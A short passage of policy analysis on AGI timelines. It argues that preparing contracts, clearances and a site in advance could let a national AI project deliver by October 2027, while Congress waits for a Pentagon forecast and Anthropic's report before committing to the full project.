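Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when AGI takes longer. A national project that takes 18 months to set up has trouble meeting the 2027 limit. Preparing contracts, clearances and a site in advance would help. If set-up then took nine months, a program that started in January 2027 could begin delivering in October 2027. The preparation would cost far less than the project, and Congress could put off deciding on the full project until it had seen the Pentagon's forecast and Anthropic's promised report on its own pace.
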